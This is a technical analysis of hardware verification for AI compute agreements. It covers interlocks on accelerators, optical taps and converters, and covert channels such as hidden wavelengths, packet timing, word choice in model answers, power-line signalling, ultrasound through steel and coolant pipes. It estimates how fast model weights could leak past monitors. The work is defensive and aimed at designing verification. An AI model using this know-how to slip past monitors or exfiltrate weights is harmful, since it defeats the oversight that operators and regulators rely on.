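An interlock would need little computation for the amount of computing it covers. A wafer does about 25 × 10^15 ordinary 16-bit operations a second, roughly as many as ten Blackwell GPUs, but it exchanges only 2.4 terabits (300 gigabytes) a second with the outside. Encrypting this traffic would take about 1.1% of an H100's capacity by Petrie and Aarne's method, which is a third of what a single H100's NVLink traffic needs. The data already pass through a card with an FPGA, which converts Cerebras's own signals to standard Ethernet. Petrie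 and Aarne suggest FPGAs for part of the guarantee processor, so this card is an obvious place for that part. The card can be replaced in the field, so it would have to be inside the enclosure.

The direct links between wafers need the same treatment, because an interlock on the Ethernet side alone would not cover them. StorageReview describes these links as switch-free connections within and between racks.

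Because a wafer has so few exits, most of its activity never leaves it. Each wafer has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory, which can exchange 43 petabytes a second with the cores. For every byte that can leave the wafer, about 140,000 can move between its cores and memory. On an H100, memory traffic is only about three times the combined capacity of NVLink and PCIe. Recomputing samples of a wafer's work is also harder. A guarantee processor as fast as one Blackwell streaming multiprocessor could repeat about 0.5% of a Blackwell GPU's work, but only about 0.05% of a wafer's.

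Guarantee processors can read more of the intermediate results when a model is large. A wafer's 44 gigabytes of memory is too little for a leading model, so Cerebras spreads the layers over many wafers and passes the intermediate results from one to the next. Xie and colleagues estimate that a model with 1.6 trillion parameters and a context of a million tokens needs at least about 20 wafers, or 40 to serve 256 requests at once. With an interlock on every backpack, the guarantee processors can read the intermediate results at 20 points. Sealing each rack of three wafers in one enclosure would hide about two-thirds of those points.

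For training large models, Cerebras has kept the weights in a separate memory unit that streams them to the wafer one layer at a time and updates them afterwards. The guarantee processor would then receive the weights at every step, which it doesn't on a GPU because they stay in HBM. But the memory unit does part of the training itself, so it would need an enclosure and a guarantee processor too. Cerebras is also pairing its wafers with AMD and Amazon accelerators that process the prompt before the wafer generates the answer, so a seal on the backpack covers only the generation step.

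This visibility may not last. ServeTheHome reports that the CS-6 will have memory stacked on top of the wafer. More of the model could then stay inside the enclosure, and the interlock would have less to check.

### Racks that encrypt their own connections

Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia says is in full production, has rack-wide encryption. Someone who taps the cables between trays can't read the data, so the enclosure doesn't have to cover those cables. This protection would be hard for a third party to add, because its interlock would have to encrypt traffic at each GPU's full NVLink bandwidth of 3.6 terabytes a second, four times that of an H100.

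But the encryption doesn't detect drilling or stop an attacker who opens a GPU to extract its keys. It also doesn't limit what the owner computes, since it was designed to keep a customer's work secret from the data centre. When the owner is also the customer, it protects the owner's secrets from everyone else, including the verifier. A guarantee processor without the right keys couldn't read the encrypted data either, so Nvidia would have to give it keys or build it into the protected system.

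One possible place for the guarantee functions is Nvidia's BlueField-4 processor. According to StorageReview, BlueField-4's ASTRA system provides a single point of control for setting up and isolating large AI systems. A rival government would still have to trust Nvidia's keys and firmware, and the arrangement would not cover other companies' racks. VentureBeat contrasts Nvidia's approach with that of AMD, which has prioritized open standards for its Helios rack.

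Where the verifier does accept Nvidia's encryption, smaller enclosures become more practical. Technicians can already replace a compute tray while an NVL72 is running, according to Semiconductor Engineering. If each tray were a sealed unit with four GPUs, a technician could swap a faulty one for another, which would have to authenticate before joining the encrypted network. Nobody would have to open an enclosure in the data hall, and the interlocks would cover groups much smaller than 72 GPUs.

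### Opening and resealing

Some faults will still require someone to open an enclosure. Petrie and Aarne would prefer that nobody ever did, and list the frequency of maintenance as one of the main uncertainties about the whole design. They want rules for access that prevent an owner from disguising tampering as repair. A procedure might look like this:

1. The owner names the enclosure and the fault, and both sides sign a permit that expires after a few hours.
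2. The guarantee processor erases its session keys, stops signing certificates and disarms any destructive tamper response.
3. Inspectors watch a technician open the enclosure and replace the part, and they take custody of the old one.
4. The guarantee processor tests every accelerator against its record, including those the technician had no reason to touch.
5. The technician fits a new cover, and the guarantee processor enrols a new key from it.

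Anyone who can forge or misuse a permit can switch off the alarm. The guarantee processors could limit the damage by refusing a permit when more than, say, 1% of the site's enclosures are already open.

Diagnosis should happen before anyone asks for a permit, and it can be slow. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by wrong numerical results to seven servers, but finding the causes took between several hours and several days. They now run the same training steps repeatedly on a suspect server and compare the results, a test that works equally well on a sealed server. The guarantee processor would need this test too, because wrong answers from a faulty chip look much like cheating by the owner. Nvidia's new racks can also test themselves without stopping work, according to WWT, an IT company that republished Nvidia's technical account. Loose or noisy connections are harder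 to diagnose. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, complained in August 2025 that the first NVL72 racks were unreliable and lacked good diagnostic tools, and errors in the rack's backplane could take hours to isolate and fix.

The amount of supervision depends heavily on the size of the enclosure. If 5% of accelerators fail each year, a site with 10,000 has about 500 failures. If inspectors open a rack for each one, they visit the data hall about ten times a week, and each visit exposes 72 accelerators, or 36,000 exposures a year. If spares let every rack wait for an annual visit, inspectors open 139 racks a year, for 10,000 exposures. With sealed trays, each failure exposes four accelerators, or 2,000 a year, and inspectors can supervise the repairs in a separate workshop. About two trays would arrive each working day, which one team of inspectors could probably handle.

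## Optical links that cross the enclosure

Data must enter and leave an enclosure of any size. At current speeds, copper cables reach only three to five metres, so optical fibre carries nearly all the data leaving a rack or pod. A pod of 576 GPUs with one 800-gigabit network port each can send out about 460 terabits per second this way, far more than through any other opening in the enclosure.

Fibre is also hard to monitor. An ordinary receiver measures the brightness of light at one expected wavelength and turns the readings into bits. The owner's hardware could hide information from it by adding a second wavelength, changing the polarisation (the direction in which the light wave vibrates) or sending packets slightly early or late. MIRI lists all of these as ways to misuse a fibre that a verifier already monitors. A hidden wavelength may be the most dangerous, because at 100 gigabits a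 second, roughly the speed of one lane in a current transceiver, it could carry a one-terabyte model out in 80 seconds.

A small shaker hidden in the enclosure could also transmit data by vibrating a fibre, even if the fibre's normal traffic contained nothing hidden. Commercial instruments can detect vibration along kilometres of fibre by measuring how it changes the light inside, and MIRI expects that optimised hardware could receive megabits a second this way.

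A designer can check and encrypt the data before a laser turns it into light, copy the light to a monitor, or convert the light to an electrical signal and back at the enclosure wall.

### Checking data before they become light

An interlock can sit between the compute die and the transceiver, the component that converts electrical signals to light and back. It works on ordinary digital data, so it uses none of the link's optical power and needs no extra transceivers. Encryption adds almost no delay and, for network traffic, takes little circuitry.

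Encryption also limits what a malicious transceiver can reveal, because the transceiver receives only encrypted data. But the die might signal to the transceiver by another path, such as a management wire or small fluctuations in the power supply, and the transceiver could turn that signal into a change in the light's polarisation. The die also controls the timing and length of each packet, and both remain visible from outside unless the interlock evens them out.

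An owner who chooses the encryption keys could also use them to send hidden data, because a key should look random and so does a well-coded message. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the owner and the verifier generate keys jointly. In a flexHEG, the guarantee processor would generate them, which solves the problem as long as the owner can't influence its random numbers.

### Copying the light with a splitter

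A passive splitter sends part of the light to its destination and the rest to a monitor. It has no electronics, adds no meaningful delay and can't alter the data. The cost is a weaker signal. If a fraction *f* of the light continues to its destination, the loss in decibels (dB) is

loss = −10 log₁₀ *f*.

| Split (destination/monitor) | Loss to the destination | Loss to the monitor |
|---|---|---|
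| 50/50 | 3.0 dB | 3.0 dB |
| 70/30 | 1.5 dB | 5.2 dB |
| 90/10 | 0.5 dB | 10 dB |
| 95/5 | 0.2 dB | 13 dB |

Real splitters lose a little more. Neox Networks' *Understanding Network TAPs vs SPAN Visibility* lists a maximum loss of 3.9 dB for a 50/50 split in multimode fibre, the cheaper kind that data centres use over short distances. The company still recommends 50/50 for high-speed links because it gives the monitor a clear signal.

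Links in AI clusters can rarely tolerate the loss from a 50/50 splitter. A common type of 400-gigabit link for single-mode fibre, which has a narrower core and a longer reach than multimode fibre, tolerates a total loss of about 3 dB. Based on the component losses in Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, four connectors account for 1.4 dB, 100 metres of fibre for 0.04 dB, and a 90/10 splitter with its joints for up to 0.76 dB. The total is at most 2.2 dB, which leaves a margin of at least 0.8 dB. A 50/50 splitter would raise the total to more than 4.7 dB, and the link would fail.

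Multimode links can tolerate even less added loss. Cankaya finds that a splitter works on them only at a 95/5 ratio, and only if the cable runs directly between the machines without patch panels. The monitor would then get too little light, and no suitable amplifier exists at the wavelength these links use. Splitters are also difficult to add to Google's TPU pods, because the fibres carry light in both directions at the same wavelength. The parts that separate the two directions, together with Google's optical switches, already use up much of the permitted loss.

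Even on single-mode fibre, the monitor may receive too little light. A typical transmitter puts 1 to 2 milliwatts into each lane, so a 90/10 splitter gives the monitor 0.1 to 0.2 milliwatts. This is just feasible at 56 billion symbols a second, where a good research receiver needs about 0.11 milliwatts and more sensitive detectors, already in volume production, need about 0.06. At 112 billion symbols a second, the rate of the next generation of links, the best simple receiver Cankaya found needs 0.33 milliwatts. The splitter would have to divert between a sixth and a third of the light, or the monitor would need an amplifier.

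These calculations assume that every link is in good condition. Measurements from Meta's data centres show that received power varies widely from link to link, and lasers weaken with age. Cankaya expects even half a decibel of extra loss to cause noticeably more failures across a large fleet.

A splitter also doesn't block anything, so the verifier detects hidden wavelengths and polarisation changes only if the monitor can measure them. MIRI suggests switching a single sensitive instrument at random among many fibres and keeping secret from the owner exactly what it can measure. This might deter a covert adversary, who can't know which tricks would go undetected, but not an overt one.

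### Converting the light at the wall

Optical-electrical-optical (OEO) conversion removes hidden optical signals. A box at the wall converts the incoming light to bits and uses a new laser to send only those bits on. The original light never leaves the enclosure, so its extra wavelengths and polarisation patterns don't either. An instrument outside also can't probe the fibre inside for vibration, because the fibre no longer runs through the wall.

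Conversion alone doesn't remove messages in the data, and a box that forwards each packet immediately also preserves much of its timing. To remove timing patterns, the box has to hold packets and release them on a fixed schedule. Cankaya and colleagues consider a 10-millisecond window. A chatbot's users would hardly notice the delay, since a model takes around 30 milliseconds to produce each token. The delay matters more in training, because accelerators exchange data constantly and each could do 10^13 operations in the 10 milliseconds it spends waiting.

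The delay from conversion itself is much smaller. The closest available figure is for devices that clean up signals on copper cables. Each adds about 60 nanoseconds, the time light takes to travel through 12 metres of fibre. OEO conversion probably adds at least that much, and more if the box also corrects errors. A link between two sealed pods would pass through two boxes. OEO conversion does work on multimode links where a splitter does not, because the new laser gives the fibre on each side of the wall its own full power budget.

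The number of transceivers depends mostly on whether the pod trains models or only runs them. Cankaya's example is a pod of 256 Nvidia H100s that produces 385,000 tokens a second. With its packaging, each token takes about 250 bytes, so the whole pod sends out

385,000 × 250 × 8 ≈ 0.77 gigabits a second.

One 400-gigabit link could carry this hundreds of times over and could load a one-terabyte model in 20 seconds. Each converted link needs two transceivers, one facing each way, so a main link and a spare would need four. This agrees with MIRI's estimate of "a handful" for an inference pod. The estimate assumes that one pod does all the work of answering a prompt. If one pod processed the prompt and another generated the answer, they would need more links to exchange large intermediate results.

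For training, MIRI estimates hundreds of transceivers per pod. If each of the pod's 256 H100s has one 400-gigabit link to the outside, the enclosure wall needs 512 transceivers, two per link. A Blackwell pod with 576 GPUs would need 1,152 if every GPU's port led outside, though many clusters have fewer links between pods than within them.

| | Interlock before the laser | Passive splitter | OEO conversion |
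|---|---|---|---|
| What it stops | Readable data and undeclared connections | Nothing directly; allows later checks | Hidden wavelengths and polarisation; timing patterns if it re-times packets |
| Added delay | Almost none | Almost none | Probably tens of nanoseconds or more; milliseconds with re-timing |
| Effect on optical power | None | Loses 0.5 to 0.8 dB at 95/5 or 90/10 | New power budget on each side |
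| Extra transceivers, inference pod | None | None, but a receiver for the monitor | A handful |
| Extra transceivers, training pod | None | None, but receivers, which many links can share | Hundreds |

MIRI would have the verifier control the conversion, which puts the verifier's equipment on the owner's main data path. An interlock inside the enclosure makes this easier to accept, because the verifier's equipment then handles only encrypted data. The owner could also put splitters on both sides of that equipment to confirm that it forwards the data unchanged. An inference pod can support both the interlock and the conversion, which complement each other because the interlock controls the data and the conversion controls the light.

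The converter is more complex than a splitter, whose fused glass an inspector can examine with a microscope. A fast transceiver needs a sophisticated signal processor, and Cankaya warns in the working draft that securing the supply chain for such a chip, even to one government's satisfaction, takes years and expensive infrastructure.

### Taps that send only hashes

Cankaya and colleagues' network tap, which records hashes of the traffic at the edge of the site, is a rival to the guarantee processor. Their gateway handles outgoing data in three steps:

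1. An "active warden" overwrites the parts of each packet's header that software normally fills with arbitrary numbers, since the owner could hide messages there. It then releases the packets on a fixed schedule.
2. The verifier's processor computes a hash of the contents of each group of packets.
3. The owner's equipment re-sends the hashes at controlled times, so that the verifier's processor can't leak secrets through their timing. Splitters let the owner recompute the hashes and let the verifier confirm that they arrived unchanged.

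The warden needs numbers that neither side can choose, because whoever chose them could use them as a code. Each side therefore picks a number and commits to it, and only then do both reveal their numbers, *a* and *b*. The warden uses

*r* = *a* ⊕ *b*,

where ⊕ compares the numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. If either side chose at random, *r* is random too.

A hash doesn't reveal the data it was computed from, but a verifier who guessed a customer's message could hash the guess and look for a match. Cankaya proposes to prevent this by drawing the boundaries between hashed groups so that there are too many combinations to try.

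Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much an owner could still smuggle past the gateway:

| Hidden channel | Estimated capacity | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of packets in each 10-millisecond window | 19 bits per window, or 1.9 kilobits a second | Fix the number for each connection |
| Order of packets from different connections | Potentially very high | Fix the order |
| Pretended hardware failures | About 1 kilobit a day | Investigate unusual failure rates |
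| Choice of words in a model's answers | 0.1 bits per token, or 40 megabits a second for 200,000 busy GPUs | Recompute the answers more exactly |

The last channel is by far the most serious, because at 40 megabits a second an owner could use it to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. It exists because recomputation has to tolerate rounding differences. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* focuses on measuring the size of this leak. If a permitted computation predicts a token with probability *p*, the token carries −log₂ *p* bits that the computation doesn't explain. A token predicted with 93% probability leaves about 0.1 bits unexplained, and one predicted with certainty leaves none. Exact recomputation is becoming more practical, since the Chinese developer DeepSeek has released software that makes a large model's results repeatable to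 the last bit, apparently with little loss of speed.

A guarantee processor would have the same leak, because the words also pass through its interlock. OEO conversion doesn't help either, because the words are legitimate data.

With the tap, the two sides don't have to trust the same chip, and the verifier gets evidence it can re-examine with new software years later. But the owner has to keep the original data. Cankaya's estimate of 600 gigabits a second for 200,000 GPUs comes to about 6.5 petabytes a day, most of it overhead around the tokens. A tap that only records also can't enforce a promise, whereas a tamper-responsive flexHEG is meant to.

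Amodo Design, a British hardware engineering company, has examined whether taps would work in real networks. Its *Network Tapping for AI Verification* compares the available technologies and, according to Cankaya's working draft, concentrates on power budgets, reliability and delay. The draft describes splitting at 53 to 112 billion symbols a second as an open question that Amodo is still investigating. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, published after July 2026, Amodo says it is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200s.

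The gateway is less advanced. Cankaya and colleagues' Python simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, a twentieth of what the 256-GPU pod sends out. Another group has built an active warden for 100-gigabit links from a programmable switch, which suggests that speed won't be the obstacle. Nobody had yet built one into the circuits of an FPGA, which Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably require.

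### Sampling a training run

Hashing all the traffic of a training run is impractical because the owner couldn't store the originals. The links out of Cankaya's 256-GPU pod carry up to 205 terabits a second, counting both directions. Cankaya would put a splitter on every link and use an optical switch to connect one randomly chosen link at a time to a processor that captures about 0.01% of the traffic. The owner would have to show which declared computation produced each captured block of numbers.

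Such thin sampling can still be effective. If a secret job accounts for 1% of the traffic, a verifier who samples about 300 random blocks has a 95% chance of capturing at least one from that job. Every link has a splitter, so the owner can't avoid sampling by sending the job's traffic over a quiet link.

The optical switches are in short supply. Giving each pod one switch would take about 58,600 switches for the 15 million H100-equivalents that Cankaya takes as the world's current stock, and about 390,000 for the 100 million expected by 2027. Manufacturers made around 10,000 switches in 2023 and, according to one forecast, will make more than 50,000 a year by 2029.

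A more basic limit is that optical splitters don't work on copper, so taps miss any traffic that stays on copper inside a rack. Cankaya thinks Nvidia's planned 576-GPU rack could train an early-2026 frontier model by itself. As racks grow, optical taps may therefore capture less of each training run, unless the links inside the racks also become optical.

### When the transceiver moves beside the chip

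In most switches and servers, the transceiver is a removable module in a cage on the front panel. Electrical signals cross the circuit board to reach it, so a designer can insert an interlock along the way. Co-packaged optics (CPO) moves the transceiver into the same package as the switch or compute chip, so the signal leaves the package as light.

The commercial case for CPO is strong. SemiAnalysis reports that copper limits a group of tightly linked accelerators to one or two racks, and that making copper links faster is slow and difficult. CPO can carry at least as much data through the same space and connect much larger groups.

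*Architectural Trends in Optical Interconnects for the AI Scale-Up Fabric* (Alavirad, 2026), a presentation by a research architect at Dell, describes a continuum from linear pluggable optics, which are still removable modules, through near-package optics to CPO. All three are "linear", meaning that the main chip drives the optics directly, without a signal processor in between to recover the bits. An interlock would therefore have to add its own signal processor to read the data, which makes even the removable module less useful for this purpose. Alavirad expects linear pluggable optics to reach the market first in the NIC, the component that Petrie and Aarne consider most promising for an interlock.

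Co-packaged optics (CPO) are arriving in switches first. In March 2025 Nvidia announced Quantum-X Photonics, an InfiniBand switch with 144 ports of 800 gigabits a second, or 115 terabits a second in total, and planned to release it that year. Its Ethernet counterpart, Spectrum-X Photonics, was due in 2026, with versions of about 102 and 410 terabits a second. In October 2025 Broadcom announced Tomahawk 6 Davisson, a 102-terabit Ethernet switch chip with CPO. Removable modules have not disappeared, though. Nowell and Roberts (2026), in the Cisco presentation *400G, 800G, and Terabit Pluggable Optics*, still asked whether they were "dead or alive" for AI.

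Accelerators are further behind. Nvidia's Rubin generation still connects the GPUs in a rack with copper, using new signalling that doubles the bandwidth of each lane, according to SemiAnalysis. Optical parts that could replace the copper are in development. In March 2025 the American company Lightmatter announced the Passage L200, an optical chip designed to share a package with accelerators or switches. It planned to release the chip in 2026, in versions that carry 32 or 64 terabits a second.

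Using CPO in a switch does little to weaken a flexHEG, because the accelerator at the other end of the fibre still has a NIC, and an interlock there works as before. The designer loses only the option of placing an interlock between the switch chip and its ports.

CPO on the accelerator would be a much bigger change. Scale-up traffic would leave the package as light, with no wire outside where an interlock could read it. An accelerator that also used these links to reach the wider network might not need a separate NIC. OEO conversion at the enclosure wall would restore an electrical signal, but it would require many transceivers, and the owner would lose most of the benefit of CPO. A Rubin GPU exchanges 3.6 terabytes a second over NVLink, or 14.4 terabits a second in each direction. If those links were optical and crossed an enclosure around each GPU, they would fill 18 ports of 800 gigabits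 a second and need 36 transceivers per GPU. A pod of 576 GPUs would need 20,736.

### Where an interlock could still go

Enclosing all the optically linked accelerators together avoids that problem. This works well for inference because a pod can use any kind of link internally and still have only a few ordinary fibres crossing the wall. But as with any large enclosure, the interlock can read less of the work.

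For training across many pods, an interlock is better placed inside the accelerator's package, between the compute die and the optical chip. There it could read all the traffic before it was converted to light, and several accelerator makers might eventually buy the same optical chip with the interlock built in. But the interlock would have to handle the full speed of the links, and each manufacturer would have to agree to it before finishing the design, because it could not be added later.

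Another option is to tap the traffic at the switch. Cankaya proposes a "tapswitch" for copper networks, in which the switch chip copies a sample of its internal digital traffic to a monitoring port. This adds no delay and very little circuitry, and it should also work in a switch with CPO. This approach also depends on the manufacturer, although there are fewer switch designs than accelerator designs. It wouldn't cover accelerators that connect directly to one another, as TPUs do.

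A simpler device could limit the amount of data without reading it. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which bandwidth limits separated training from inference, and mentions an Amodo prototype that limits each tray with a programmable network card. This approach needs no hashes or recomputation, but it can't identify which model is running. It also needs a component on the data path, so CPO on the accelerator could leave no place for it either.

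### Tests still to do

The most urgent experiment is to put splitters on a few hundred working links and compare their error rates with those of untouched links over several months, because a short laboratory test would miss errors caused by dirty connectors and ageing lasers. The trial should cover both 56 and 112 billion symbols a second, since a tap that works only at the slower rate would soon be out of date. It should also include fibres from a switch with co-packaged optics.

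OEO conversion needs a test on a real training job, with every link between two pods passing through two converters. The test should mainly measure the change in training speed, because the delay of a single converter doesn't show how often the accelerators would have to wait for it. A separate team should build transceivers that send data by a second wavelength, by polarisation and by timing, then try to get a message past both the converter and the verifier's monitor.

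Someone also has to measure the traffic that crosses the edge of an AI data centre. Cankaya estimates it from the number of tokens a pod can produce and allows up to 100 times as much for everything else. The real mix of file transfers, maintenance sessions and diagnostics could change how much an owner can hide. Amodo's pilot could supply some of these measurements, as could a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, which has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team there attacks the equipment and publishes the results, including the failures.

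## Hidden data channels through radio, sound, power and coolant

An interlock or an optical converter controls only the data that pass through it. If a transmitter inside the enclosure can reach a receiver outside by radio, sound or a power cable, the owner can send prompts to an undeclared model and collect its answers while the monitored fibres carry only declared traffic. The guarantee processor's certificates would be genuine but would not cover the hidden exchange.

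For treaty verification, MIRI proposes limiting hidden traffic to a few kilobits a second, whereas people who guard secrets usually try to stop such leaks altogether. A limit is much cheaper than stopping every leak, and AI work moves so much data that a few kilobits a second may be of little use. The proposal comes from a May 2026 survey that one researcher completed in three weeks without building or testing anything. Most of the transmission rates it cites are other people's measurements, but many of its claims about defences are the author's estimates.

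### The limit on any channel

The Shannon-Hartley theorem gives the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry data:

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + SNR).

*C* is the rate in bits per second, *B* is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the signal's power at the receiver divided by the noise power. Real equipment always falls somewhat short of *C*. A verifier who can limit the band and the SNR can therefore cap the rate without knowing how the owner's transmitter works.

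Suppose the owner can use a radio band 1 gigahertz wide and the verifier wants to hold the leak to 1 kilobit a second. Then *C*/*B* is one millionth, and

SNR = 2^0.000001 − 1 ≈ 6.9 × 10⁻⁷,

or about −62 dB. The signal has to be some 1.4 million times weaker than the noise.

When the signal is this weak, *C* is about 1.44 × *B* × SNR, so each tenfold cut in the leak requires lowering the SNR by another 10 dB. A wider band doesn't help the owner, because a receiver that covers twice the band also collects twice the noise. This holds only if the noise covers the extra frequencies, so a verifier who relies on jamming has to jam the whole range.

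A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each is 5.6 × 10¹¹ bits. Leaking it through a hidden channel at 5 kilobits a second would take 1.12 × 10⁸ seconds, or about three and a half years.

### Radio

Computers give off radio waves without any added hardware, and software can vary these waves to carry data. In BitJabber, a 2020 experiment that MIRI cites, ordinary desktop memory transmitted 300 kilobits a second at very short range and 100 kilobits a second through 15 cm of concrete. At the higher rate, transmitting the 70-billion-parameter model would take about three weeks.

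Solid metal stops these signals easily. At the frequencies BitJabber used, every 7 micrometres of mild steel absorbs about 9 dB, so a 1 mm sheet absorbs more than 1,000 dB. Signals leak out through the doors, vents and cable holes. Some enclosures built to a US National Security Agency specification reduce radio signals by 100 dB, but that standard is hard to meet for a pod of AI racks, which needs a lot of air, power and fibre. MIRI would accept a cheaper enclosure and add jamming, in which the verifier fills the band with noise that the owner can't predict.

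The verifier also has to detect hidden transmitters despite the noise from its own jammer. It can switch the jammer off at unpredictable moments, too briefly for the owner to react. It can also give the sensor a copy of the noise to subtract, and commodity radios have reduced the noise by 39 dB this way. If the sensor can detect only signals at least as strong as the leftover noise, the owner can still transmit undetected at 39 dB below the jamming, which allows about 180 kilobits a second over a 1 GHz band. The remaining 23 dB has to come from shielding, or from a sensor that averages for longer to pick out fainter signals.

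MIRI combines shielding and jamming in one formula,

SNR ≤ *aP* / *J*,

where *P* is the power the owner can transmit undetected, *a* the fraction that gets through the shielding and *J* the power of the jamming. This works between neighbouring racks, where a metal sheet weakens the signal and a jammer aimed at each rack drowns out the rest. It is too optimistic for a receiver outside the pod. MIRI's jammers are inside the enclosure, so the outer wall weakens the noise as much as the signal and leaves their ratio unchanged. The wall still helps against that receiver, but only by pushing the signal below whatever radio noise already exists outside.

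### Power cables

A program can also send data by making a computer draw more or less power. Guri, Zadov and colleagues (*PowerHammer*, 2018) did this with ordinary computers and received 1,000 bits a second at a computer's power cable, but only 10 at the building's electrical panel. Added hardware would send data much faster, since household adapters that carry internet traffic over mains wiring reach several megabits a second.

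The usual defence is a filter that lets the supply current through and blocks higher frequencies. Mains power alternates at 50 or 60 hertz, but a filter that cut off just above that would waste a lot of power, so commercial filters leave a band of several kilohertz open. Guri and colleagues used a signal below 24 kilohertz, so part of it could fall within that band.

MIRI estimates how much data a pod with 64 power cables could leak. With 10 kilohertz of bandwidth open, each cable can carry up to 10 kilobits a second if the signal is as strong as the noise, and up to 67 if it is 100 times stronger. The pod could then leak between 0.64 and 4.3 megabits a second. At the highest rate, the 70-billion-parameter model would be leaked in full in a day and a half. Filters alone therefore miss the target by a factor of hundreds. MIRI expects that jamming the open band would reduce each cable to tens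 of bits a second. At 30 bits a second per cable, the pod would still leak about 2 kilobits a second.

In the later working draft, Cankaya puts radio and power lines first among the channels to close. The draft also lists the lack of a mass-producible power filter as an open problem, because workers now assemble and test the best filters largely by hand.

### Sound in air and metal

*Indoor airborne ultrasonic wireless communication using OFDM methods* (Jiang and Wright, 2017) reports sending data through air by ultrasound at 800 kilobits a second over 0.7 metres and 180 kilobits a second over 6 metres, with purpose-built equipment and a clear line of sight. The metal panels that block radio also block this channel. Sound passes very poorly between air and steel, and MIRI calculates that a steel panel, which has two such surfaces, weakens it by about 88 dB. Each right-angled bend in a vent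 weakens sound by 15 to 25 dB. Pausing the jammer to listen is also much easier with sound than with radio, because sound takes about 3 milliseconds to travel a metre and radio takes about 3 nanoseconds.

An ultrasonic transmitter fixed directly to the metal does not have to send its signal through air. *A high-performance ultrasonic system for the simultaneous transmission of data and power* (Lawry, Wilt and colleagues, 2013) reports sending 17 megabits a second through a steel wall 63.5 mm thick. PNNL's *Ultrasonic Modem* (2026) reports a link that sent power in and data out through as much as 91 cm of stainless steel. An enclosure that blocks radio very well can therefore still be nearly transparent to sound. Schneier on Security's *Transmitting Data Through Steel* (2011) pointed out this weakness in rooms shielded against eavesdropping.

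The defence is to leave no continuous solid path from the racks to the outside. MIRI would keep air between the racks and the enclosure and put vibration isolation under the racks. Both also break electrical contact, which stops signals from travelling through the metal. The pipes are still a solid path, because they have to run from the racks to the outside.

### Coolant

A coolant pipe offers several paths at once, since sound can travel along its wall or through the water, and the water also conducts electricity. The measured rates vary enormously:

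- Heifetz, Shribak and colleagues (2021), in *Transmission of Images on High-Temperature Nuclear-Grade Metallic Pipe with Ultrasonic Elastic Waves*, sent 10 kilobits a second along 1.8 metres of steel pipe heated to as much as 230 °C. They were looking for a way to get data out through the containment wall of a nuclear reactor.
- Chakraborty, Saulnier and colleagues (2015), in *Low-power, low-rate ultrasonic communications system transmitting axially along a cylindrical pipe*, managed 100 bits a second over 4.8 metres with only 5 milliwatts, whether the pipe was in air or filled with water and immersed in it.
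- In a review of research on water networks, Fishta, Raviola and Fiori (2023), in *From Radio to In-Pipe Acoustic Communication for Smart Water Networks*, describe a test over 73 metres of a real city main that achieved 2.5 bits a second. Echoes from the network's many branches limited the speed.

None of these teams was trying to smuggle out as much data as possible, so the results don't set an upper limit. A data centre's pipes are closer in length to the laboratory ones than to a city main, but they have bends and joints that a straight test pipe lacks. MIRI thinks that sound in water could carry far more than hundreds of bits a second, but acknowledges that there are few strong case studies. It also calculates that electrical signals in the water could carry hundreds of kilobits a second or more over 2 metres, though nobody has checked this by experiment. The calculation counts only thermal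 noise in the water. Pumps and power supplies would add more noise, so the real figure is probably lower.

MIRI proposes breaking the water column by letting the coolant fall through air into a transparent tank inside the enclosure. An electrical connection would ground the water to the enclosure wall. Sound can't cross the air gap efficiently, and inspectors could see any fibre threaded through the pipe. A closed inner coolant loop doesn't block sound as well, because sound passes through the metal wall between the two loops.

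The break complicates the plumbing. With eight racks of 250 kilowatts each, nearly 50 litres of water a second would flow through the tank. The water loses its pressure and picks up air as it falls, so a pump has to restore the pressure.

A tank, jammer or heavy power filter may be reasonable for a pod, but fitting one to each of several thousand sealed boards would be impractical. Small enclosures would probably need a larger one around them to contain radio and sound.

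### How good the evidence for each defence is

MIRI's list of defences leaves out magnetic fields and heat because they carry data too slowly to matter under a kilobit limit. Slowly changing magnetic fields can carry data through a metal cage, at up to 40 bits a second in one experiment with ordinary computer hardware. *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) compares published channels of this type and lists heat at 1 to 8 bits an hour.

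| Channel | Proposed defence | Evidence for the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | Metal enclosure, jamming and monitoring | Measurements of shielding and of noise subtraction separately; no test of both on AI racks |
| Power cables | Filters and jamming | Filters are on sale; the leak that remains after jamming is MIRI's estimate |
| Sound in air | Metal panels and bent vents | Measured losses at metal surfaces; the total is a calculation |
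| Sound in metal | Air gaps and vibration isolation | MIRI's reasoning |
| Coolant | Falling water and grounding | MIRI's reasoning |
| Magnetic fields and heat | None | Low rates in published experiments |

Hidden fibre is a separate problem, but it has the same remedies as other optical channels. Inspectors would have to search for concealed transmitters. MIRI's estimate suggests that the equipment is affordable. The countermeasures that rely on jamming are the least certain. Cankaya calls a hardware test of jamming "low-hanging fruit" for electrical engineers because it needs little more than household electronics.

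### Whether a kilobit a second is safe

The answer depends on what the owner wants to move. The table assumes a leak of 5 kilobits a second and 16 bits per token of text.

| Data | Size in bits | Time to leak |
|---|---|---|
| A 256-bit key | 256 | 0.05 seconds |
| An answer of 1,000 tokens | 16,000 | 3 seconds |
| A 70-billion-parameter model, 8 bits each | 5.6 × 10¹¹ | 3.5 years |
| One full set of training updates for that model, 16 bits each | 1.1 × 10¹² | 7 years |

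In ordinary synchronous training, groups of accelerators exchange a full set of updates at every step, which takes seconds. Even if the owner compressed the updates a thousandfold, each exchange would take two and a half days. MIRI therefore seems right that a few kilobits are useless for this kind of training, although nobody has tested it.

If the allowance of 5 kilobits a second applies to each pod rather than to the whole site, it protects less well against stealing or smuggling a whole model than the three-year figure suggests. A data centre with 100,000 GPUs has about 174 pods of 576 GPUs each. If each pod leaked a different part of the model at that rate, and receivers outside the building could pick up all the signals, the whole model would be out in about a week. An agreement should therefore set the allowance for the whole site.

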